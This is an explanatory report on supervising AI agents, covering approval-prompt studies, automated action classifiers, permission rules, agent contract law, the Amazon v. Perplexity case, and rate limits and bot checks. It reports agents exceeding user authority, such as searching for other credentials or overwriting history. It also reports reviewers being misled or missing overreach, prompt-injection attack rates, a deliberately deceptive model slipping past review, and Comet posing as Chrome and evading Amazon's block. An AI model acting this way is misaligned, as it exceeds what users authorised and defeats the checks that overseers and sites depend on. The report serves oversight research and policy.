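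So most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. It is uncertain whether connecting the facts helped further. After adjustment, connecting them reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Where the violation depended on several linked steps, which is where a ledger is most needed, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

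Better screens also take longer to read. The median decision took 33 seconds with the ledger, compared with 16 with the conventional prompt. At 33 seconds each, 50 prompts would take the shop owner nearly half an hour. People using the ledger also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests, 85.8% compared with 91.7%.

When Hossain and colleagues had the monitor block actions directly, without any person involved, the number of malicious runs in which an agent did something unauthorised fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 with one small AI model, and from 58 to 7 with another. Each model completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. This control works without human oversight, provided that the user has stated the restriction and the monitor has a complete record of the agent's actions. When records were incomplete, blocking every uncertain case cut completed legitimate work to 76.7%.

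### Setting the rules in advance

A standing rule is a permission the user sets in advance for a class of actions: allow, ask or never. The user can decide calmly, before prompts pile up, and a "never" rule still applies overnight.

Yan tested how well people outside the software industry use such rules. The 113 participants each supervised a scripted agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions belonged to the assigned tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group of 34 decided on every action. For another 44, a model let some actions through and asked them about the rest. The remaining 35 first wrote four standing rules, covering spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

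The rule writers blocked the least overreach, 39.6%, compared with 59.6% for the people who decided on every action and 53.9% for those with a model's help. Only the first of these gaps remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rule writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts, and they approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 by hand, and "allow" rules had let through the other 15.

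Yan's study could not establish why the rule writers approved so readily. Part of the difference is a selection effect, because people who chose "never" for a category didn't see its prompts and would probably have refused them. But even with those automatic refusals included, 60% of the overreach went ahead in this group, against 40% among people who decided on every action. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already protected themselves. Participants reported high control under all three designs, so their sense of control was a poor guide to how well they were protected.

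"Ask" was a reasonable choice because most categories mixed wanted and unwanted actions. A "never" rule on spending would have blocked the airport ride that the user had requested. A "never" rule on private information would have blocked only overreach, but the rule writers could not have known that in advance, and just 10 of the 35 chose it.

The non-specialists in Yan's study mostly postponed the decision, but many developers give permission so broadly that little control remains. Anthropic found that by June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node program, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether.

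Narrower rules would help both groups. Yan suggests that software could notice repeated approvals, such as for messages to one recipient, and offer a rule for that recipient alone. Salerno and colleagues caution that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference, in which case the software would turn a bad habit into a permanent rule. Unlike a spending cap on the supplier's server, plain-language rules also need something to sort actions into categories correctly. In Yan's technical test, the model that did the sorting failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have covered.

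### Why the catch rates differ so much

The experiments give very different impressions of how well people review agents:

| Study and condition | Reviewers | Bad requests | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary prompts | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 non-specialists | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
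| Hossain and colleagues, ledger | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

How often bad requests appear probably explains some of this. People watch more closely after refusing a request than after approving forty harmless ones, when they expect the next to be harmless too. In real use, bad requests are rare. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a typical 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 720 needed review and the company's automated reviewer refused 7, about one in a hundred of those reviewed. In this respect Anthropic's experiment is much closer to ordinary work than the other two.

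Frequency can't be the whole explanation, since Anthropic's testers caught only 17% even early in their sessions. The tasks also differed. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers only had to review, whereas Anthropic's testers saw the prompts during a coding exercise. Yan's participants read plain descriptions such as "add $12 travel insurance", which are easier to understand than a shell command.

The studies also count different things as bad. Anthropic used clearly dangerous commands, while Yan counted any action outside the assigned task, so some of the approvals in Yan's study were not really mistakes. For example, 88% of the people who decided on every action let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. Hossain and colleagues recommend an experiment that varies only the share of bad requests, which would show how much their frequency matters.

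### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues expect oversight skills to decline, which is a deeper problem than tiredness. People who hand work to an agent practise that work less, so they gradually become worse at judging it. They also step in less often and lose track of what the system is doing. This leaves them poorly prepared for a rare and serious failure. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation in 1983.

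Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training on their approvals would favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make later users even less careful.

The experiments support only part of this argument. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study happened within one session, and a break might reverse it. Loss of skill would take months, so the other two studies were too short to show it. Yan's participants took about 11 minutes, and Hossain and colleagues' took about 20. Growing less careful is also not always a failure, because some trust is reasonable once an agent has been right five hundred times.

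Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often across a long plan and in real time. This difference explains why the task is harder, but it doesn't show that people couldn't learn it. They also reject the objection that better tools will solve the problem, arguing that no interface can make up for an exhausting shift or a reviewer's lack of expertise.

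The remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose include asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, grouping related actions into one review, rotating staff, and planting known errors to see who catches them. Anthropic's swapped command was a planted error, and a company could run a similar test on its own staff to learn whether the 13.6% figure applies to them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that planting errors is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the results in performance reviews. A small shop owner with nobody to rotate with could still group related prompts.

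Sending people fewer prompts might be the most effective change. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and finds that referring more actions to that reviewer can be less safe than referring fewer. To illustrate with Anthropic's catch rates, suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day, five of them dangerous. If all 500 go to the owner and she catches 5% of the dangerous ones, she stops one every four days. If a filter sends her only the 20 most suspicious actions, including four of the dangerous ones, and she catches 17% of those four, she stops about two every three days. The filter has to be good, though, because she never sees the dangerous actions it misses.

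### What automated review misses

An automated reviewer doesn't tire as a person does. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes the original design of one such system. Read-only actions went ahead without review, and so did edits to files inside the project, because developers can usually undo those edits. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, went to a classifier built on one of the company's own models. A quick first pass leaned towards blocking, and the classifier reasoned at length only about actions that this pass had flagged. It received the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations couldn't lead it to a bad decision.

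When the classifier refuses an action, the agent looks for a safer route. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the software brings in a person, or ends the run if it has no way to reach one. The classifier should, for example, block an agent from searching through files for other credentials after a login error. The PocketOS deletion, which involved a different product, began in roughly this way.

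The classifier let through 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. In most of these misses, it identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not agreed to let Claude overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

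Ambiguous instructions make this much worse. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on tasks in which the goal was clear but the permitted targets or the level of risk were not. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the user's authority. Its classifier did not check file edits inside the project, which made up over a third of the actions that changed something. Among the actions it did check, it still missed 70.3% of those that went beyond the user's authority and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

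These results don't contradict the 89%, because Anthropic's experiment used obviously dangerous commands. Ji and colleagues scored the classifier against an answer key, not human reviewers, so their figures don't show that people would have done better. Still, given their results, the 89% shouldn't reassure someone whose instruction is as loose as "keep the shop stocked". Ji and colleagues tested the April version, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public.

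As a compromise, the model can flag actions for a person to decide on, as it did for one group in Yan's study. The model flagged all seven overreach actions, along with three that the tasks required, and the participants then approved 46% of the overreach. Blocking every flagged action would have stopped all seven, but also the three required ones. Whether blocking is better depends on how much the user would have minded overreach such as the lounge pass.

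### Who checks the reviewer

Safety depends on the user's attention when a person approves each action, and on how well the reviewing model has been tested when review is automated. So far, the company that built the agent has usually done most of that testing, and it has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. Anthropic, for example, reports that business users of auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests.

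Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, attacked auto mode for Anthropic with synthetic examples of harmful behaviour. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But the success rate averaged 0.09% with auto mode off, so nearly all of the protection came from the models. Automated review made more difference in OpenAI's Codex, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with review.

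OpenAI monitors how often its reviewer refuses actions and how often users overrule it, and has people and AI systems try to fool it. The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which the agent exceeded its instructions. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers misled it into approving commands, and they don't expect systems of this type ever to give firm guarantees. They also say the reviewer can't be relied on against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look harmless.

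Recent versions of Claude Code nevertheless start interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode, where a classifier reviews actions, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode*. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A classifier's approval also may not satisfy a law that requires human oversight.

Users can still set standing rules alongside the classifier. In Claude Code, a rule that forbids a tool applies even in the mode that skips other checks, and an "ask" rule prompts the user in every interactive mode that would otherwise allow the action. A shop owner with a similar agent could forbid it to delete anything and require a prompt when a day's orders total more than £500, leaving the rest to automated review. The order for 400 units would then be waiting for her approval in the morning, probably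 as the only prompt on the screen. Splitting it into ten wouldn't avoid the prompt, because the limit applies to the day's total.

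## Can an agent accept terms of service, and can terms keep agents out?

Before the overnight agent could order anything, it had to tick a box accepting the new supplier's terms of service. The owner was asleep and has never seen them. If the tick binds her, she has a contract for 400 units on whatever terms the supplier chose. A supplier that doesn't want to deal with software might also try to use those terms to keep her agent out. American law mostly settled about 25 years ago that a contract made this way is binding. The question of whether terms can keep agents out reached a federal appeals court only in 2026, after Amazon tried to block a shopping assistant made by the AI company Perplexity.

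### Agreement without a reader

Courts judge assent, the legal word for agreeing to a contract, mostly by what a party did and how a reasonable person would have understood it. For online terms, American courts generally ask whether the site gave reasonable notice of the terms and whether the visitor then clearly signalled agreement, such as by clicking a button next to them. They don't ask whether the visitor read the terms.

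In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), an early case on automated access, Verio's software queried a domain-name registrar's database every day to find sales leads, and each reply came with terms that restricted such marketing. Verio argued that it had never agreed to them. The appeals court held Verio to the terms because it admitted knowing about them and had kept taking the data. The ruling therefore relied on what people at Verio knew. The shop owner knows nothing about her supplier's terms, so for her case we have to turn to legislation.

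### Statutes that let software bind a person

Two American statutes deal with contracts made by machines. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a 1999 model state law that every state except New York has adopted, and the E-SIGN Act is a federal law from 2000. Both use the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing what it does at the time. UETA's official commentary describes such a program as a tool of the person who uses it, and it is not a legal agent despite the name.

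Under section 14 of UETA, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the resulting terms. The overnight order fits this rule well because the supplier's web shop is itself an electronic agent. The drafters had in mind simpler programs that follow preset instructions, but in their commentary they anticipated software that learns from experience and left courts free to read the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly.

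Section 14 removes the need for a human reviewer, but ordinary contract law still determines what the terms are. A court might therefore find that the shop has a contract but refuse to enforce an outrageous clause hidden in the terms. It might also have to decide what counts as reasonable notice when the visitor is software. An AI agent can process forty pages of terms in seconds, so in one sense it has better notice than a human customer. Whether its owner has notice is less clear, because the usual rule that a principal is taken to know what her legal agent knows doesn't obviously apply to a tool.

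Under E-SIGN, nobody can deny a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". This condition is easy to satisfy when the owner set up the agent, gave it the task and let it use her account. She clearly isn't responsible for an order that a thief's agent places using her stolen password. The case is harder when an attacker plants instructions on a web page and the owner's own agent follows them, because the agent and the account are hers but the attacker directed the action. Neither E-SIGN nor UETA has a specific rule for this, and UETA leaves attribution to the circumstances.

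### Undoing the order for 400 units

Suppose the owner had stayed up, placed the order herself and typed 400 instead of 40. Section 10 of UETA lets individuals undo such errors when they deal with another party's electronic agent, but only if the site gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. She must also notify the supplier promptly, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have benefited from them. The supplier can't remove this right in its terms.

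Section 10 covers an error made by the individual, so it is doubtful that it helps when her agent makes the same slip. She could argue that if the agent's tick counts as her act when the contract forms, the agent's mistake should count as hers when she wants to undo it. That seems fair, but the official commentary treats an electronic agent's error as a system error and leaves it mainly to the general law of mistake. Even winning that argument might not help her much, because most web shops show an order summary before payment. The summary gives the customer an opportunity to correct the quantity, and her agent clicked past it.

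The general law of mistake is harder to satisfy. In the United States, a party who alone was mistaken can usually escape a contract only if she did not bear the risk of the mistake and either enforcement would be unconscionable or the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it. A supplier that has never dealt with the shop has no particular reason to find an order for 400 units strange, and if its website accepted the order automatically, nobody there considered it.

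Singapore's highest court faced that problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an automated program. In April 2017, an oversight at Quoine cut off the price data that kept its market supplied with orders. The exchange's software then began closing other customers' positions and bought ether from B2C2 at 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the going rate. B2C2's program quoted that price by default when market data ran short. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

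Quoine argued that the trades were void for mistake, which required B2C2 to have known about the mistake. Only programs had taken part in the trades, so the majority asked what the man who wrote B2C2's program had known or believed from the time he wrote it until the trades. He had chosen the fallback price in case the program lacked data, and the judges did not find that he had meant to exploit other people's errors. The court upheld the contracts and ruled that Quoine had broken its agreement by reversing the trades. Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered it obvious that something had gone badly wrong.

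The majority's method works for programs like B2C2's because they are deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output. The programmer wrote the rule that set the price, so his reasons for writing it are good evidence of what the program was for. An AI agent has no equivalent person. Its developer trained a general model and never thought about this supplier's products, while its user wrote one sentence about keeping the shop stocked. If the supplier also used an AI agent to accept orders, a court could question everyone involved and find that none of them had considered a quantity of 400. Under the programmer test, nobody would have known of a mistake, so the defence would almost never succeed.

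Mance's question is easier to apply to AI agents because it doesn't depend on what anyone thought at the time. It would also stop a company from benefiting from an obvious error simply because it had automated its sales desk. But traders would be less certain that a completed trade would stand. If a selling agent writes out its reasoning and its log contains a remark that the order looks like a typing error, a court would have to decide whether the supplier knew of the error. *Quoine* doesn't settle this, and the trial judge expected the law on knowledge to develop further as artificial intelligence replaced human decisions.

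In 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can choose to enact. Like the American statutes, it allows contracts without human review. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's action to whoever uses the system for that purpose. Its provision on unexpected actions is closer to Mance's view than to the majority's in *Quoine*. A party may not rely on an action if it knew or should have known that the other party could not reasonably have expected it. The shop would still lose a dispute about 400 units, an ordinary quantity for a wholesaler, but might win one about 400,000.

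### Terms written for agents

Since an agent can accept terms, a website can also use its terms to set rules for agents. Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) treats using the service as agreement, and account holders agree on behalf of everyone who uses their account. Amazon also has separate Agent Terms. ConductAtlas' *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements* summarises them as forbidding agents to imitate human behaviour or bypass CAPTCHAs, and requiring truthful answers to prompts that check for a human visitor. An agent must also put its name in the user-agent string, a line of text in each web request that identifies the software making it. The wording that ConductAtlas reproduces also requires an agent to stay away altogether if Amazon asks it to.

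ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in platforms' terms, lists Amazon's identification clause as unique among the 352 platforms it compares. In early 2026, eBay instead changed its user agreement to prohibit "buy-for-me" agents and automated ordering without human review, unless eBay has given permission. Amazon has also announced rules requiring its sellers' agents to identify themselves and stop on request.

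Suppose the overnight supplier's terms prohibit AI agents, and the owner's agent ticks the box to accept them without telling her. If that binds her, she is in breach as soon as the contract begins. The supplier could probably cancel the order or close her account. But if it recognised the agent and shipped the goods anyway, it would have trouble objecting to the agent later.

### How Amazon came to sue Perplexity

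Amazon's dispute with Perplexity began before Comet, the Perplexity browser that led to the lawsuit. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), written by Amazon's lawyer, gives Amazon's account. In November 2024, Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed, and it agreed to stop. In August 2025, Amazon found agents from the new browser working inside customers' own accounts. Comet identified itself as Google Chrome. Amazon asked Perplexity to label its agents, Perplexity refused, and Amazon introduced a technical block. A new version of Comet got around the block within 24 hours.

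Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law from 1986, and a similar California statute. According to *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond what it was authorised to do, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The law is attractive to websites because they can use it against a company that never accepted their terms.

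On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order before trial. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she found "strong evidence" of a violation, barred Perplexity from using agents to access Amazon's systems, and ordered it to destroy the Amazon data they had obtained. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures had its users' permission to enter their Facebook accounts, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this was not enough once Facebook had sent a cease-and-desist letter. By the same reasoning, Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as the shopper's.

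The injunction never took effect. The Ninth Circuit paused it within days, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported, and heard the appeal in June. Judge Eric Tung said at the hearing that much of the case depended on "the proper analogy", according to a Reuters report reprinted by Stockopedia. He suggested that perhaps the user was handing Perplexity a key and Perplexity was then entering Amazon's computers. Perplexity instead compared its assistant to the autofill function that types a shopper's address into a form.

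### Who "accesses" the website?

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. The judges decided that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers at all, so they did not need to decide whether it had authorisation, which both sides had argued about at length.

The judges worked through what happens when a shopper asks the assistant for a product, which Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out in order:

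1. The browser on the shopper's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers work out the next step and send an instruction back.
4. The assistant carries out the instruction in the shopper's browser, which sends any new request to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers exchange data with the shopper's computer, and only the shopper's computer exchanges data with Amazon. Under earlier case law, "access" means entering a computer system, and the judges concluded that Perplexity's machines had not entered Amazon's.

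The judges also rejected the argument that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers through the assistant. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and they considered the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The person using the tool was the shopper, who had chosen to go to Amazon and request something there. They added that the CFAA is also a criminal law, and courts resolve doubts about criminal laws in favour of the accused, a principle called the rule of lenity. If Perplexity's conduct were hacking, shoppers who used the assistant might be accomplices. The California claim failed for the same reasons.

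EFF, the digital rights group that had supported Perplexity in court, welcomed this as a sensible technical reading of the law. But the reasoning has a weak point, because calling the assistant a tool establishes that it isn't the one accessing the site, but not whose tool it is. The shopper says "find me a kettle", and Perplexity's servers determine every click after that. According to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), Amazon argued that this control made the assistant's actions Perplexity's own. The judges decided that this degree of control was not enough, and left open how much would be.

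In a comment on *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), law professor Eric Goldman recalls a case that fits badly with the ruling. In 2007 Ticketmaster won a lawsuit against RMG, which made software that ticket brokers used to buy scarce tickets quickly. If the user of a tool is always the one who acts, Ticketmaster should perhaps have sued the brokers. Goldman suggests two ways to reconcile the cases. Courts could examine how much a software provider does to help its users, though this would lead to costly and inconsistent litigation. Alternatively, Amazon might win on other legal grounds, as Ticketmaster did.

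### Why the design of the system mattered

The ruling depended on a detail of engineering that a shopper would never notice. If Perplexity had run the browser on its own servers, the shopper could have typed the same request and received the same kettle, but Perplexity's computers would have been in direct contact with Amazon's. The judges distinguished earlier cases in much the same way:

| Design | Computer that contacts the site | Does the company "access" the site? |
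|---|---|---|
| Browser extension that collects data already sent to the user (*Meta v. BrandTotal*) | The user's | No |
| Assistant in the user's browser, instructed by the company's servers (*Amazon v. Perplexity*) | The user's | Probably not |
| Service whose own systems caused messages to be sent on the site (*Power Ventures*) | The company's | The court assumed so |
| AI agent in a browser on the developer's servers | The developer's | Undecided |

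This limits the ruling's usefulness for unattended agents. An agent that works while its user sleeps often runs on a provider's servers, because the user's laptop may be closed. If the shop's overnight agent ran that way, it would fall into the last row, where a court could treat its developer more like Power Ventures. The developer could avoid this problem by running the agent on a computer in the shop, which would change the legal position but wouldn't make anyone safer.

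The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that Comet's assistant could not operate without the user's direction, and that the analysis may differ for agents that need less direction. A shop owner who tells an agent to "keep the shop stocked" has not chosen which websites it visits. The Act requires intent, and it is harder to say that she intentionally accessed the website of a supplier she had never heard of. The intent requirement raises further difficulties in criminal cases.

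The appeal concerned only a temporary order, so the judges decided what was likely on the evidence so far. They did not rule on authorisation or on the $5,000 loss. The court denied Amazon a rehearing on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something that was contradicted by evidence from its own servers. That could matter because the judges limited their decision to the record before them.

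### Contract claims after the ruling

The judges chose not to decide whether Amazon's terms were enforceable. In a footnote quoted by McCarthy, they wrote that Amazon can still control who uses its site through "private terms of service". A contract claim doesn't depend on who "accessed" a computer, so a customer who promised not to send an unlabelled agent breaks that promise by sending one, whichever machine contacts the site.

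An earlier dispute between LinkedIn and the scraper hiQ shows that this route can work. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that scraping public LinkedIn profiles was not access without authorisation under the CFAA. But as Ropes & Gray point out, the trial court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

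HiQ had accepted LinkedIn's terms itself, but in Comet's case the obvious party to Amazon's terms is the shopper. Amazon could sue its own customers, but it would struggle to prove much loss from a single order, and few retailers want to sue their customers. To sue Perplexity, Amazon would need either evidence that the company had also accepted the terms or a claim in tort, the law of civil wrongs. Wilson Sonsini mentions two torts: tortious interference, which can cover inducing someone to break a contract, and trespass to chattels, which covers interference with property such as a server. Courts have not yet settled how either applies to an AI agent.

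The more practical remedy is to block the agent or close the account. In September 2026 Amazon started blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. Constantin reports that Muse's users saw a pop-up about a breach of the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". The terms justify the block, but the site needs software to enforce it. A site can therefore exclude only the agents it recognises, and agents that don't identify themselves are difficult to recognise.

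### Should a shop be able to refuse its customers' agents?

Amazon mainly argues that a business may choose whom it deals with. Its spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Kaba says that an unlabelled agent prevents Amazon from managing security risks, and points to reports that attackers could hijack Comet with planted instructions. He also argues that agents make shopping worse. Comet might miss the best price, for example, and it doesn't offer to add a product to an existing delivery.

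The appeals judges were not persuaded by the evidence for these harms. They said an injunction "would impair consumer choice" and hold back a new technology. Customers can judge for themselves whether an assistant makes shopping worse, and they can stop using one that buys badly. Security is a stronger concern, because a hijacked agent can harm people other than its user, and the shop may have to handle the refunds.

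Perplexity argues that users have a right to choose their own assistant, and that Amazon objects because software doesn't look at advertisements. Insurance Journal (2025) notes that Amazon was developing its own shopping agents, including one called Buy For Me that shops across other brands, which gives it a reason to keep rivals out that is unrelated to safety. In a brief described on the Knight Institute's page *Amazon v. Perplexity AI*, the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union warned that Amazon's reading of the CFAA would discourage journalists and researchers who use automated tools in the public interest.

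Moving the dispute into contract law removes the threat of prison but doesn't resolve the conflict. Goldman worries that if every site sets its own rules for agents, people will have to check each site's permission before doing ordinary things, and may break a contract without knowing it. But he also asks why the law shouldn't support a site owner who has stated a clear preference. He argues that owners need to be able to keep attackers out, but will claim more than they need if the law allows it.

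Amazon wants agents to identify themselves and wants the right to refuse them all, and these demands should be judged separately. Requiring identification places little burden on users and would help a shop investigate fraud or set a lower spending limit for software. A right to refuse every agent burdens users much more, especially on a site with few substitutes. At present, an agent that identifies itself also makes itself easier to block. Perplexity declined to use a label that, according to Ropes & Gray, would have allowed Amazon to identify its assistant and block it. As long as an honest label mainly makes an agent easier to exclude, developers have a good reason to leave it off.

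Legislators could separate the two. Senator Mark Warner's proposed AI AGENT Act is one attempt to write federal rules for AI agents. His earlier ACCESS Act, introduced with two other senators in 2019 but never passed, would have required large communications platforms to let users delegate the management of their accounts to a registered third party. A similar rule for online shops could require agents to identify themselves and forbid large sites to turn them away without a reason such as fraud or excessive traffic. A law that only required agents to identify themselves would mostly give sites a more reliable way to block them.

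## What happens to rate limits and bot checks built for people?

Before the overnight agent reached the supplier's terms of service, it had to get past the technical barriers that websites use to manage automated visitors. A rate limit caps how many requests a visitor may send in a given time. Bot checks are meant to distinguish software from people, or welcome software from unwelcome software. A server can enforce a rate limit with nobody present, but the people who chose the numbers usually had human visitors in mind.

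### How a rate limit counts

Many rate limits use a token bucket. The tokens are counters, unrelated to OAuth's access tokens. The server keeps a bucket of at most *b* tokens for each account or key and adds *r* tokens per second until the bucket is full. Each request uses one token. If the bucket is empty, the server refuses the request, usually with error code 429, "Too Many Requests". The textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* gives the same definition for network packets.

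A visitor can send at most *b* + *rt* requests in *t* seconds, however it times them, because it starts with at most *b* tokens, the server adds at most *rt* more, and each request uses one.

Suppose the supplier gives each account a burst allowance of 60 requests and a refill rate of one per second. The shop owner opens a page every 20 seconds for an hour a day, which makes 180 requests if each page counts as one. She uses a twentieth of the refill rate while she browses and never notices the limit. An agent that works around the clock can use all of it:

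| Visitor | Requests in 24 hours | Multiple of the owner's use |
|---|---|---|
| Owner, browsing for an hour | 180 | 1 |
| One agent at the limit | 60 + 86,400 = 86,460 | about 480 |
| 100 agents with a key each | 8,646,000 | about 48,000 |

No key ever broke the rule. But 1,000 customers like the owner would together send the supplier 180,000 requests a day, and the hundred agents would send 48 times as many.

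Rate limits built for people count requests per identity. They protected the server because each identity belonged to one person, who was slow and had to sleep, and because few people opened a second account. With agents, the limits still cap the requests from each key, but they are less effective at capping the total load, and they fail to cap it if keys are free and anyone can create as many as they like.

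Counting requests also doesn't measure how much work each request creates for the site. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), a study of AI search agents, cites Wikimedia Foundation figures showing that AI bots account for roughly 35% of Wikipedia's page views but over 65% of its most resource-intensive requests. People mostly read popular pages, which Wikimedia keeps in regional caches, while bots more often request obscure pages that its main data centres have to supply.

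### What the bot checks assume

Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that more than half of the traffic reaching sites on Cloudflare, which handles traffic for over 20% of the web, is now automated. Much of this traffic is unrelated to agents carrying out tasks for people. In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report that 52% of requests from crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare could identify were for AI training. A site has to distinguish between these kinds of traffic before it can treat them differently.

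A CAPTCHA sets a task that people find easy and software used to handle badly, such as picking out the traffic lights in a grid of photographs. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich built a system that solved every picture puzzle they tried from Google's reCAPTCHA v2, and agents now pass many human checks during ordinary tasks. Sites that rely on a CAPTCHA also assume that whoever passes it stays in control afterwards. Lee and Elmore, in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, describe sessions that switch from person to agent and back. For example, a shopper might browse a store and then have an assistant check out. Even if the shopper solved the CAPTCHA personally, that wouldn't show who placed the order.

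Cloudflare, where Lee and Elmore work, offers an alternative that monitors behaviour, including cursor movements, throughout a session. The product is widely used, with 206 million evaluations in one day across 73,438 customer zones, but these figures don't measure how often it mistakes a person for a bot.

Most sites do little to block bots. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 65.3% of 21,491 sites tested let all ten automated visitors through. DataDome sells bot protection, so it benefits from an alarming result, and some of those sites may have had little worth protecting.

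Checks can also block legitimate agents. A bank might block an account that logs in from London and Singapore within an hour, because no person could travel that fast. Gradient, an investor in browser-agent companies, points out that an agent running in the cloud can trigger this "impossible travel" alarm while doing what its user asked.

A site's robots.txt file lists the pages that crawlers should leave alone. It was designed for bots rather than people, and it relies on bot operators choosing to read it and comply. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) examined 130 self-declared bots in their university's web logs and found that bots complied less with stricter rules and that AI search crawlers rarely checked the file.

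AI companies disagree about whether the file applies to agents. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, OpenAI and Perplexity say it may not apply when a user's question prompts the visit, whereas Anthropic says all three of its bots respect it. The exemption is reasonable when someone asks about a page and waits for the answer, because the software does roughly what a browser does. It is harder to justify for the overnight agent, whose owner had never heard of the supplier.

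Checking a user-agent string works only if the client is honest, because any program can copy Chrome's. Perplexity's Comet did so before Amazon sued. Meunier and Major (2026) note in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that the reason can be innocent, since an agent may use Chrome's underlying software and identify itself as Chrome so that pages display properly. Lists of known network addresses are not much better, since many bots rent their addresses from cloud companies.

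### Requests that declare an agent

Meunier, of Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, are drafting a standard that replaces the unverified name with a cryptographic signature. It is known as Web Bot Auth and works as follows:

1. The agent's operator creates a private key and publishes the matching public key at a web address it controls.
2. The agent signs each request with the private key. The signature covers at least the domain that the agent is contacting, and the request states where to find the public key and when the signature expires.
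3. The site fetches the public key, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature.
4. The site can then log, limit, allow or block everything signed under that web address.

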